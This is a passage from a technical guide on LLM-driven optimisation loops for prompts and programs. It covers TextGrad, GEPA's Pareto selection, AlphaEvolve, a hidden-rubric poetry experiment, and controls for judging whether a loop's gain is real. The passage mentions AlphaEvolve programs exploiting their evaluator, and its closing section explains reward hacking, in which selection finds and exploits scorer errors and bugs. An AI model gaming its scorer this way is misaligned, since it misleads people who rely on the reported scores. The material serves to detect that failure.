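In a longer chain, each link needs at most one extra call to pass the criticism back. If the prompt is used for many questions, TextGrad joins the criticisms from a batch of them before rewriting it. The rewriting model can also see earlier versions of the prompt, which the paper compares to momentum in numerical optimisation. The new version then replaces the old one.

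TextGrad can revise a single answer as well as a prompt. Revising answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 51% to 55%. GPT-4o solved 23% of hard programming problems at the first attempt, 31% with Reflexion and 36% with TextGrad. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the gradient a metaphor, and later experiments cast doubt on whether written criticism behaves like a gradient.

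### Populations of candidates

A loop that always builds on its best candidate can get stuck. If the best prompt does well on most cases but very badly on a few, small edits may never fix those few, and the loop may already have discarded a prompt that handles them well because its average score was lower. The fourth design keeps a varied population of candidates to avoid this.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, applied it to systems that contain one or more prompts. GEPA needs a starting system, a set of training cases, and a scorer that returns text as well as a number. It first divides the cases into a feedback set, for learning, and a selection set, for comparing candidates. Then it repeats these steps:

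1. Choose a candidate from the population, using the selection rule explained below.
2. Run it on a few cases from the feedback set and save the *execution traces*, the records of each model's instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results.
3. Choose one prompt in the system, taking each in turn.
4. Show a model that prompt, the traces, the scores and the scorer's comments. The model works out which parts of the prompt helped or hurt, and rewrites it.
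5. Run the new version on the same few cases. If it scores higher than before, add it to the population and score it on every case in the selection set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

Traces help because a final score gives little information about a long process. One of the test systems answers questions that need facts from two documents. It searches once, summarises what it finds, and writes a second search query. The original prompt for this step was only an instruction to produce a query from the question and the summary. After reflecting on traces, GEPA wrote a page of guidance on searching for what the first document lacked. For instance, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the next search should name the region. With GPT-4.1 Mini, accuracy on this task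 rose from 38% to 69%.

The selection rule borrows the idea of a *Pareto front*, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats all round. Suppose the shopkeeper from the flask example now wants one prompt that writes descriptions for every product, and has scored four prompts on four products:

| Prompt | Flask | Lunchbox | Umbrella | Lamp | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7.25 |
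| B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6.5 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.5 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.75 |

GEPA finds the top score for each product and keeps the prompts that reach it. It drops D, which never reaches a top score. C ties with A on the flask, but GEPA drops it too because A scores at least as well as C on every product and better on two. A has the top score on three products and B on one, so the next round starts from A with probability 3/4 and from B with probability 1/4. A loop that kept the two prompts with the best averages would have kept A and D and lost B, the only prompt that produces good text about lamps.

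Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule on four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, leaving the rest of GEPA unchanged. The average score rose from 48.8 to 61.3 with Pareto selection, to 54.9 when every round started from the best candidate, and to 54.0 with a beam of four.

They also compared GEPA with two established methods. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples groups of answers and adjusts the model's weights towards the better ones in each group. MIPROv2 searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples to put in a prompt. These are the average scores over six tasks:

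| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | no result |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | no result | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA led GRPO by about six points and MIPROv2 by about seven. GRPO still won on competition mathematics, by 38% to 32%.

The paper's best-known claim is that GEPA used "up to 35x fewer rollouts" than GRPO. A *rollout* is one run of the system on one case, with its score. The figure comes from an instruction-following test, where GEPA reached its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO had a budget of 24,000. But GEPA's whole run on that test took 3,593 rollouts, and nobody could have known at rollout 678 that it had already found its best prompt. GEPA's full budget averaged 3,936 rollouts over the six tasks, about a sixth of GRPO's. On the instruction-following test, GEPA gained only 1.7 points,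 and GRPO finished a point below the starting prompt.

Prompts found with one model can also improve another model's scores. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts GEPA had found with Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score rose by nine points, compared with 12 for prompts found with GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from the same year, evolves programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. The system then repeats four steps:

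1. It takes some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
2. Gemini models propose edits, with a fast model supplying many ideas and a stronger one supplying better ones.
3. The evaluator runs each edited program, and can start with cheap tests so that poor programs fail early.
4. The database stores the results and chooses programs for later prompts, favouring high scores while keeping some variety.

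One of AlphaEvolve's results was a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs when applied twice. AlphaEvolve's design depends heavily on the evaluator, which its programs have sometimes exploited.

### A number, reasons or a direction

The shopkeeper's judge could give a draft six points out of ten, add that the text is too long, or advise cutting the washing instructions. The proposer learns what to change only from the last of these. Nie and colleagues (2024) call such advice *directional feedback* in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-Based Optimizers*, and found that language models optimise especially well when they have it. If the scorer gives only numbers, a model can try to work out a direction from the history and pass it to the proposer. Their optimiser, which does this, was more stable and efficient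 than earlier methods on mathematical functions and on prompts for writing poems.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, measured how much explanations help when their source knows the answer. A model had up to ten attempts at each problem and received feedback after each wrong one. In one condition, it was told only that its answer was wrong. In another, GPT-4.1 mini saw the correct answer, and a full solution where one existed, and explained the mistake without revealing the answer. With explanations, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of a set of competition mathematics problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that it was wrong. On GPQA it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same pattern with planted errors.

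Jiang and colleagues estimated how many problems each model would solve if it applied all the feedback correctly. Even with good explanations, every model levelled off below that estimate, and most of the progress came in the first two to four attempts. On the competition problems, even the best models ended 15 to 25% short of the estimate. When the researchers sorted the failures of two versions of Claude 3.7, they found that the model had not applied clear, accurate feedback in 63 to 100% of cases, depending on the task and version. The 100% figure includes the competition set, which had only 30 problems and so left few failures to sort.

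The researchers call this *feedback friction* and could not explain it. Models that were more confident in their first answers did not resist feedback more, and neither familiar subjects nor longer problems made a consistent difference. Different models also got stuck on different questions. On multiple-choice questions, models that were repeatedly told they were wrong often kept returning to the same one or two options, even though they could have worked through the rest.

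Newer models probably apply feedback better, since the newer ones in this experiment already tended to gain more from it. Still, when a loop stalls, the proposer may be failing to apply good comments, and improving the scorer's comments won't fix that. A builder can check by reading a few consecutive candidates next to the comments between them. If the feedback was to cut the washing instructions and they are still there two rounds later, the problem is in the proposer rather than the comments.

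A comment on how to improve a candidate can also be wrong. If it is confident but mistaken, it can send every later candidate the wrong way, as in ProTeGi's safeguards task. This does more harm than misreading a history of bare scores, which wastes a few attempts. The scorer should still rate the revised candidate, even if the advice sounded sensible.

### A worked run: learning a hidden poetry rubric

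*Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026), from Fulcrum Research, describes a task in which an agent gets scores from a judge but no explanations, and cannot see the judge's rubric. The agent writes a prompt for a poem generator and chooses how many poems to request. The generator writes them on topics from a training set, and the agent receives the judge's score for each poem. It can repeat this until it has used all the scores it is allowed. At the end it submits one prompt, which the researchers test on topics the agent has not used.

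The researchers wrote five rubrics, each inspired by a poet's style. A rubric awards points for separate features of a poem and gives partial credit, so the score rises a little when an agent discovers one feature. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the poems and Claude Opus 4.6 judged them. Four models took turns as the agent.

Some judges are harsher than others, so the researchers put all results on a common scale:

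```
normalised score = (S - blind mean) / (rubric-visible mean - blind mean)
```

S is the judge's average score for the agent's prompt. The blind mean is the average score with no guidance, and the rubric-visible mean is the average when the rubric is shown. A normalised score of 0 means the agent learned nothing useful, and 1 means it did as well as if it had read the rubric. Scores above 1 are possible because seeing the rubric does not guarantee the best possible prompt.

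The run that Girit and colleagues describe in detail used Claude Fable 5 as the agent against the "Milton" judge, the hardest of the five, with a budget of 1,000 scores. The agent ordered 36 batches of 8 to 20 poems. The researchers divide the run into six phases:

| Phase | Batches | Poems scored | Range of batch averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Style screen | 1–5 | 42 | 3.0–4.1 |
| 2. Calibrating the judge's scale | 6–9 | 42 | 3.9–4.6 |
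| 3. Feature mining | 10–12 | 32 | 3.7–4.4 |
| 4. Accumulation of positive features | 13–26 | 206 | 4.7–6.5 |
| 5. Counter-tests | 27–29 | 36 | 3.4–5.2 |
| 6. Validate and stop | 30–36 | 120 | 5.7–6.7 |

The agent began with a general request for skilled poetry, and the resulting poems averaged 3.3. It then tried four styles: contemporary free verse (3.0), the manner of current literary magazines (3.25), traditional formal verse (3.4) and high Romantic verse (4.1). These 42 poems gave it a rough direction, and the next two phases raised scores only slightly further.

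Most of the improvement came in the fourth phase, when the agent combined features that seemed to earn points. Batch averages climbed from 4.7 to 6.5 over seven batches, then stayed between 5.1 and 6.0 for the next seven. The three counter-tests all scored lower, one as low as 3.4. A sharp drop after a deliberate change is useful evidence about which features matter, even though these batches would look like failures in a loop that only pursues higher scores.

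The last seven batches averaged 6.3 across 120 poems, and the submitted prompt scored 6.19 on the new topics. The best single batch scored 6.67, so reporting that figure would have overstated the result by about half a point. Girit and colleagues calculate that the agent closed 91% of the gap to a prompt that includes the rubric. If the mean score without the rubric was close to the first batch's 3.3, the mean with it must have been about 6.5.

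The scorer in this run returned only numbers, so the agent had to infer the reasons for the scores itself. Girit and colleagues found that agents compared high-scoring poems with low-scoring ones, guessed what the judge was rewarding, and designed batches to test each guess. They judged Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 more systematic about this than GPT-5.5. Nie and colleagues' optimiser works in a similar way, but the agent here could also choose the experiments likely to be most informative.

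It was one run, chosen as an illustration. Across all five judges, with three runs each, Fable 5 did better than the other agents on small budgets but did not improve at the largest one, where it scored about the same as the older Opus 4.6. The agents also tended to leave part of their budget unused. In the Milton run, the agent ordered 478 poems in total, less than half of what it could have ordered.

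### Settings to choose

An agent like Fable 5 makes many of these choices as it goes. In most loops the builder has to fix them in advance, and the papers made quite different choices:

| Method | What the proposer reads | New candidates per round | What survives | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | Best earlier candidates with scores (20 in the line-fitting test) | Up to 8 | The best on the list | No better candidate, or a step limit |
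| Self-Refine | All earlier drafts and feedback | 1 | The latest draft | Feedback finds nothing to change, or 4 rounds |
| ProTeGi | One prompt and its errors, four at a time | Up to 8 per parent prompt | The best 4 | 6 steps |
| GEPA | One prompt, with traces, scores and comments | 1 | Every candidate that is best on some case | The rollout budget runs out |

**History length.** If the history is too short, the proposer repeats mistakes it can no longer see. A long history takes more computation to read in every round and may be full of poor examples. Yang and colleagues found that weak candidates in the prompt could mislead the proposer, especially early on, when it had little other information. Keeping only the best candidates helps, but removes the record of what failed. A builder can preserve that record by showing the top candidates in full and adding a line or two about each approach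 that did not work. For the shopkeeper, one such line might be "Washing instructions: took the text over sixty words, score fell from seven to six."

**Number of candidates.** If each round produces a single candidate, one unlucky draft can set the direction for the next. Yang and colleagues therefore asked for several at each step. But if the number of tests is fixed, more candidates mean fewer tests for each. With 1,000 tests, you can try 100 prompts on ten cases each or ten prompts on 100 cases each. The winner among 100 prompts may just be lucky, but a search limited to ten may never reach a good idea. ProTeGi compromises by giving every prompt a few tests and using the rest on those that could still win.

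**Temperature.** This setting controls how random a model's output is. At a low temperature, the proposer makes small changes to what already works and may get stuck. At a high temperature, it tries bolder ideas, more of which are useless. Raising the temperature is a common but weak remedy for a stalled loop. When Jiang and colleagues raised it a little after each failed attempt, answers became more varied but hardly more accurate, because so many of the new answers were also wrong. Results were better when they also drew 25 answers and discarded any that the model had already tried, although accuracy still fell short of the estimated maximum. The proposer and the scorer also need separate settings. Pryzant and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for writing criticisms and edits, and 0 for the classifications that determined the scores, so that randomness would help the search without making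 the scores less reliable.

**Stopping rule.** A model that decides when to stop will often stop too soon, as ChatGPT did when it approved nearly all its own mathematics answers. A longer run can also give worse results. ProTeGi's prompts did best on test examples after about three of six steps, and Pryzant and colleagues suspected that later edits either fitted the training examples too closely or had got stuck. A common compromise is to stop after a set number of rounds without a new best score, but a lucky score can trigger this too early. In the Milton run, batch 19 averaged 6.53 and none of the next 13 batches beat it. A rule that allowed five rounds without improvement would have ended the run at batch 24, before the counter-tests and before the final batches that averaged 6.3. The builder can reduce this risk by scoring an apparent record again on fresh cases before counting the rounds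 since.

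## Testing whether the loop earned its gain

The best score in a loop's history can only rise or stay level, so every loop appears to make progress. The rise may owe nothing to the feedback. Independent attempts might have done as well, the proposer may have added general advice that any rewrite would include, the winner may have been lucky in its test, or it may suit only the cases that the loop used. Four controls deal with these explanations in turn:

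| Control | What the builder runs | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n at equal cost | Independent attempts by the same model, on the same budget | The gain came from more attempts |
| Wrong or missing scores | The same loop with false scores, or none | The gain came from rewriting, whatever the feedback |
| Repeated measurement | The winner again, several times or on fresh cases | The winner had a lucky test |
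| Held-out set | The starting version and the winner on cases the loop never used | The winner fits only the cases that selected it |

All four take the scorer's verdicts as given, so a fault in the scorer can survive every one of them.

### Best-of-n at equal cost

The shopkeeper in the flask example used four drafts and four marks, so a fair test compares the nine-point version with the best of four fresh drafts marked by the same judge.

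The extra computation is easier to overlook in larger loops. Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism makes seven model calls for each question. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) counted every token that such methods generate, including critiques and reflections, and gave the same number to a simple baseline that samples several answers to each question and takes the most common one. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks.

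In 36 comparisons, no method did significantly better than the baseline. Ten did significantly worse, though only two of those results remained significant after correcting for running 36 tests. On competition mathematics, a debate among three copies of the 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.0%, which was higher than the 61.3% for a single answer but lower than the 66.4% for repeated sampling with the same amount of compute. The models were small and had no outside scorer, so the results are stronger evidence against self-criticism than against loops with a test suite.

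Mirzaei also found that Reflexion never retried a question with the smallest model, because that model marked all its own answers correct. A builder should therefore check the log to confirm that the loop ran.

Counting only output tokens favours loops, because it ignores the growing history that the proposer has to read in every round. The right measure is whichever resource is scarcest, which may be money, scorer runs or hours. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares purpose-built systems with two baselines, using a different limit for each kind of task. The first baseline, random sampling, is best-of-n applied to programs. The second, sequential sampling, asks the model for a batch of programs, shows it a random selection of those that ran without error, and asks for another batch. It ignores scores when choosing which programs to show,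 but returns the highest-scoring program at the end.

| Task and limit | Purpose-built system | Random sampling matched or beat it | Sequential sampling matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems, $20 each | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten optimisation problems, 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Ten machine learning competitions, 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

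ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and AIDE is built for machine learning competitions. Two of each baseline's successes on the mathematical problems were ties. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so another set of runs might have changed the counts.

In a separate test, packing 26 circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve's results varied between runs and depended on the prompt. Its default prompt for the task contains expert hints, such as where to place the larger circles. The system reached its published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three with a plainer prompt. If only the loop gets the hints, the comparison measures the effect of the hints, so the loop and the baseline need the same prompt, model and scorer.

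For a builder whose loop has stalled, the most useful result comes from one of the nine problems, in which the goal is to lower a bound. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines had all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that it was easier to optimise and covered a larger class of functions. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. The reformulation, which was done by people, improved the bound far more than search alone had. When every method stops at the same score, reformulating the problem may help more than improving the loop.

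In a much larger comparison, *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) tested 66 published techniques for making generated code more readable, efficient or secure. With the model Gemma 4 31B, 51 of them beat a single attempt. Only one beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, and chance alone would produce about two such wins in 66 comparisons. Twenty-two did worse than best-of-n.

Few developers run this control. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which included a random search with an equal budget. It also cites evidence that the ranking of search strategies can reverse as the budget changes, so a builder should compare them at the budget the loop will have.

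### Where iteration wins

Some loops do beat sampling. *DUEL-EVOLVE* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model compare pairs of its own answers, estimated each answer's quality from the results, and showed the model some of the better ones before it tried again. The best-of-n baseline used the same pairwise judging without the repeated rewriting, so the comparison isolates the effect of the rewriting.

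On MathBench, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, Duel-Evolve's accuracy rose from 57% to 90% in ten rounds and eventually reached 94%. The other iterative methods also improved, while the sampling baselines stayed flat and finished more than 20 points behind Duel-Evolve. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Duel-Evolve solved 37.4%. This was over 12 points more than the other iterative methods, but best-of-n remained competitive. Karlekar and colleagues think a higher temperature helped best-of-n there by making its samples more varied.

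The methods in this test did not use equal amounts of compute. Duel-Evolve wrote 12 new answers per round on MathBench, or 1,800 over 150 rounds, and also made many comparisons. The baselines had a fixed number of samples and no rounds, so their lines on the graph had to be flat. Karlekar and colleagues acknowledge that the iterative methods use more compute. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the lead would remain if best-of-n could use as much.

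*SimAuthor* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison. Its loop writes scientific simulators, and 100 attempts in the loop use about as many tokens as 380 independent programs. The loop scored higher on all six tasks, by 0.06 to 0.26 on the paper's scale. On one task, going from 100 to 380 independent programs raised the best score only from 0.477 to 0.479, while the loop reached 0.587.

These results suggest that iteration suits long work that a model can improve part by part. A first attempt at a simulator may have a sound structure and one bad component. The next attempt can keep the structure, whereas an independent draw has to get everything right again. The machine learning competitions fit this pattern, since random sampling matched AIDE on only two of the ten, while sequential sampling matched it on six. In one competition to convert written English into its spoken form, random sampling scored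 0.933 and sequential sampling scored 0.991. Independent sampling works better for short answers, especially if the model is right fairly often and a vote or a quick check can pick out the right answer.

The proposer also has to be good enough to use what it reads. *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026) compared refinement with independent sampling for translating mathematics into a formal language. Weaker models gained more from independent samples, while GPT-5.4 gained more from refinement. Mirzaei's negative results come from small models, so they may not hold for today's strongest ones.

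### The loop with wrong or missing scores

A loop can beat best-of-n even if its scores don't help the proposer, which may write a fuller prompt just from seeing an earlier one. To test whether the scores help, the builder can rerun the loop, giving the proposer false scores or none, and check whether the result gets worse.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, ran control tests on loops that improve a prompt through written criticism, as TextGrad does. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three datasets: difficult science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operations. In the control runs they replaced the correct training answers with wrong ones, for example by adding a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the arithmetic answers. The criticism was then about how to reach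 an answer that was usually wrong.

Training on wrong answers caused no significant loss on any of the three datasets. This evidence is stronger for the "naive" runs, in which each new prompt replaced the last without a check, than for the "validated" runs, in which a new prompt replaced the last only if it scored higher on a separate set of questions. There were 30 naive runs of each version but only five validated runs of each. The chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), known as statistical power, was 0.79 in the naive runs but only 0.12 in the validated ones. The validated runs therefore provide almost no evidence about whether wrong answers do harm.

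Leaving the answers out altogether caused a significant loss in the naive runs on the lying puzzles, but not on the other two datasets. Asking the model to improve the prompt without any data helped on science and arithmetic, but naive runs with real feedback did better on arithmetic and the lying puzzles.

Melcer and colleagues argue that the prompts gained general instructions but few lessons from individual errors. Typical additions told the model to reason step by step, to answer concisely to stay within the length limit, or to avoid concluding "unknown". A criticism based on a wrong answer can lead to the same advice. In one successful prompt for the lying puzzles, the section that helped most falsely stated that every puzzle has a definite answer. That claim came from a mistaken critique, but it raised accuracy because the model had been answering "unknown" too often.

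Detailed comments did help in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments, but each comment addressed the answer the model was revising. A prompt has to work for many questions, and the details of one question rarely apply to another.

Scores can also help without the proposer seeing them, by determining which candidates it builds on. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) tested this in a loop modelled on AlphaEvolve. The proposer did about as well when it saw the best earlier programs without their scores as when it saw them with their scores, but far worse when it saw randomly chosen programs with their scores. An exploratory test by Melcer and colleagues also suggests that selection matters. On arithmetic, prompts trained on wrong answers did worse when they were also selected using wrong answers, though the result only just reached significance.

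Gideoni and colleagues' sequential sampling complicates this, because it did well even though it chose among working programs at random. Selection may matter more on some tasks than on others. A builder can find out by running two versions of the control, one that shuffles the scores the proposer reads and one that picks the earlier candidates at random. Both should use the true scores to choose the final winner. If shuffling the scores and comments does no harm, the builder can leave them out of what the proposer reads.

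### Repeated measurement and the luckiest candidate

Suppose a loop has written 30 prompts, each with a long-run accuracy of 60%. The builder tests each prompt on 50 questions and keeps the one with the highest score. For simplicity, assume the results are independent.

1. On average, a prompt gets 30 of its 50 questions right. Its score varies from test to test with a standard deviation of

```
sqrt( 0.6 · 0.4 / 50 ) = 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points
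```

2. The builder looks only at the highest of 30 scores. The highest of 30 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean.

3. The apparent best is therefore about

```
60% + 2.04 · 6.9% = 74%
```

The loop seems to have gained 14 points, but the whole gain is luck. A single prompt has less than a 3% chance of getting 37 or more of the 50 questions right (74%), but the chance that at least one of the 30 prompts does so is about 57%.

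4. The builder now tests the winner on fresh questions. Its luck in the first test has no bearing on the second, so its expected score is 60%. With 50 fresh questions, it would reach 74% again less than once in 30 tries. With 500, the standard deviation shrinks to 2.2 points, and the score will fall between about 56% and 64% in 19 cases out of 20. The gain disappears.

The size of the illusion depends on the number of candidates and the length of the test. These are the apparent best scores when every candidate's true accuracy is 60%:

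| Candidates | 50 questions each | 500 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 67% | 62% |
| 16 | 72% | 64% |
| 30 | 74% | 64% |
| 100 | 77% | 66% |

Real candidates do differ, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for that part. If s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies and e is that of the measurement error, and the errors are independent, then

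```
real share of the winner's lead over the average = s² / (s² + e²)
```

Suppose the 30 prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points around 60%. With e at 6.9 points, the real share is about 16%. The winner will lead the average by about 15 points in the test, but about 2.4 points of that lead will remain on fresh questions. In Hu and Tang's loops, which used 16 test questions, the real share ranged from 1% to 51%.

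A builder usually tests every candidate on the same questions, which keeps any candidate from gaining from an easier set. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) found that shared questions ranked candidates slightly better than separate random ones. But if the shared questions happen to suit one candidate, running it on them again will overrate it again. Repeats on the same questions average out only the randomness in the model's answers, while fresh questions also average out chance in which questions were chosen.

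Gideoni and colleagues found that noisy tests can make agent designs look better than they are. Each design was a series of calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, for solving competition mathematics problems. The search methods, including random sampling, chose designs by scoring each one on about 100 answers. On a later year's problems, the chosen designs lost more than ten points of accuracy. A simple handwritten design, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes a majority vote, lost only about five points and outperformed all of them. When the researchers scored the chosen designs ten times on the original problems, the designs were less accurate than the searches had recorded.

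Testing every design that thoroughly would be expensive, since a single evaluation can cost $1 to $10. Gideoni and colleagues suggest giving every candidate a short test and only the top 20% a longer one, which they estimate costs half as much as giving everyone the longer test. Random sampling with this two-stage test, and a comparison that accounts for the spread of each design's scores, produced a design about as good as a ten-way vote.

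The whole loop needs repeating too, because one run can do well by chance. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), language models wrote reward functions to train an agent in a grid world. On one task, refining a function step by step gave 86.7% success, while choosing the best of three independent functions gave 60.1% with the same amount of training. Even this 26.6-point gap was not statistically significant with ten runs of each method.

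### A held-out set

If the builder also uses the retest questions to help choose between candidates, those questions are no longer held out. For the last control, the builder therefore sets some questions aside before the loop starts and uses them only at the end, to test the starting version and the winner.

Hu and Tang measured how much a loop's own score can differ from accuracy on held-out questions. Small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and the loop kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 held-out questions when the fixed set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256.

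They found the same problem in GEPA's internal scores, though GEPA's published gains came from separate test sets. When sorting bank customers' messages, GEPA with 16 selection questions appeared to gain 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. When it started from an already strong prompt, the apparent gain was 25.0 points and the real gain was 4.1. With 256 selection questions and the same strong prompt, the apparent gain was 3.7 points and the real gain was 1.9. GEPA still found equally good prompts with the smaller set, because it had more of its budget left for search. A builder can reasonably use a small selection set, but should not report its scores.

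Other papers report gains that shrank or reversed between selection and testing. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the questions used for tuning and 5.2 on the test questions. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), one run gained 15.6 points in selection and lost 3.2 in the final test. A small development set can also hide real differences between prompts. Two prompts in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) both got 16 of 24 development questions right, but their scores on 120 held-out questions differed by more than eight points.

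New questions are a weaker test if they closely resemble the old ones. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used 500 held-out tasks on 254 topics, none of which the optimiser had used. The average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a real gain, though smaller than the one in selection. The shopkeeper could test the general prompt the same way, by holding out whole types of product. If the loop was tuned on ten lamps, testing the prompt on a tent would show more about whether it works for other products than testing it on an eleventh lamp.

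Longer runs need a third set of questions, because the builder also has to decide which round's version to keep. *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt whose accuracy rose from 74.1% to 88.9%. The prompt then gained so many rules for hard cases that its accuracy fell to 73.2% after 12 steps. Their method picks a version using validation questions and runs the test questions only once, on that version.

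A version that scores higher than the chosen one on held-out data may only have been lucky on that test. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) checked for this in 12 runs. The best prompt in each archive seemed to beat the one the loop had returned by 0.021 on average. But when the researchers picked the best prompt on half of the test data and measured it on the other half, the advantage was −0.001, so the apparent gain had come from luck.

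Even a small held-out set can be useful. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current prompts on 64 unused questions each, which took a tenth as much testing as the loop itself. This removed the exaggeration on average, but a single estimate was still typically off by about six points. Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 answers for a final result. At 60% accuracy, 300 answers give a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so confirming a gain of two or three points requires more answers.

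## Recognising when the loop exploits its scorer

A held-out set shows whether a gain carries over to new cases, but the same scorer marks those cases. If the shopkeeper's judge favours the words "award-winning", it will favour them on tents as well as lamps, and the false gain will pass every control described so far. This is reward hacking, which researchers call *in-context reward hacking* when it happens in a loop with the model's weights unchanged. They also use that term for harm to things the score doesn't measure, which is a separate problem.

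### Why selection finds the scorer's errors

Suppose each candidate has a true quality, and the scorer adds an error to it:

```
score = true quality + error
```

Suppose each candidate's true quality and the scorer's error on it are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer makes the same error every time it sees the same candidate. The loop keeps the candidate with the highest score.

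1. The score is the sum of two independent quantities, so its standard deviation is sqrt(1 + 1) = 1.414.

2. The highest of 10 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.539 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 lies 2.508 above it. The best of 10 therefore scores about 1.539 · 1.414 = 2.18, and the best of 100 about 3.55.

3. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each supplies half of the winning score. The true quality is 1.09 for the best of 10 and 1.77 for the best of 100.

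Choosing the top score favours large scoring errors as much as high quality, even though no candidate here was designed to fool the scorer. A perfect scorer would have picked a candidate with a true quality of 2.51 from the same 100.

When the builder tests the winner again, selection noise, the luck of a single test, disappears, but a fixed error remains, and the same scorer will give the winner 3.55 every time. Fresh cases don't help either if the error comes from something the candidate does in every case, such as calling each product award-winning. A different scorer, whose errors are unrelated to the first one's, would give the winner 1.77 on average, showing that the first score was too high.

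The size of the errors matters as well. A bell curve makes very large errors almost impossible, but real scorers can fail badly, for example when a candidate triggers a bug that awards full marks. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* when extreme values turn up much more often than a bell curve allows. For an extreme case, suppose the scorer judges 99 candidates in 100 perfectly, and the remaining one triggers a bug that gives it a score of 10 whatever its quality:

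| Candidates | Normal errors: winner's score | Normal errors: true quality | Rare bug: winner's score | Rare bug: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.35 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

With normal errors, a longer search exaggerates the gain but still finds better candidates. With the rare bug, true quality peaks at 20 to 25 candidates and then falls, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one that triggers the bug. A pool of 1,000 almost certainly contains one, and on average that candidate is no better than one picked at random.

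These figures assume independent draws. A proposer that reads its highest-scoring attempts will tend to copy whatever raised their scores, so a loop may find the bug sooner than the figures suggest and will probably keep exploiting it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings of every output would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the true measure. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and used those as scorers, both for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n. As the search continued, the small models' scores kept climbing, while the large model's scores rose, levelled off and eventually fell. For best-of-n they fitted this curve:

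```
true score = d · (a - b · d),   where d = sqrt( log n - (n - 1)/n )
```

The constants a and b depend on the scorer, and d measures how far selection has moved the output away from what the model normally writes. It grows slowly, from 1.2 for 10 candidates to 1.9 for 100 and 2.4 for 1,000. The term with b is the loss from the scorer's errors, and beyond d = a/(2b) this loss grows faster than the gain from further selection.

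*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how little selection can achieve with a poor judge, again with no training. The small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then judged them from the problem and program alone. Hidden unit tests measured whether the programs worked. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the true one. When the judge chose from 16, the gap grew to 59 points, but the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

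### What happened to 23 essays

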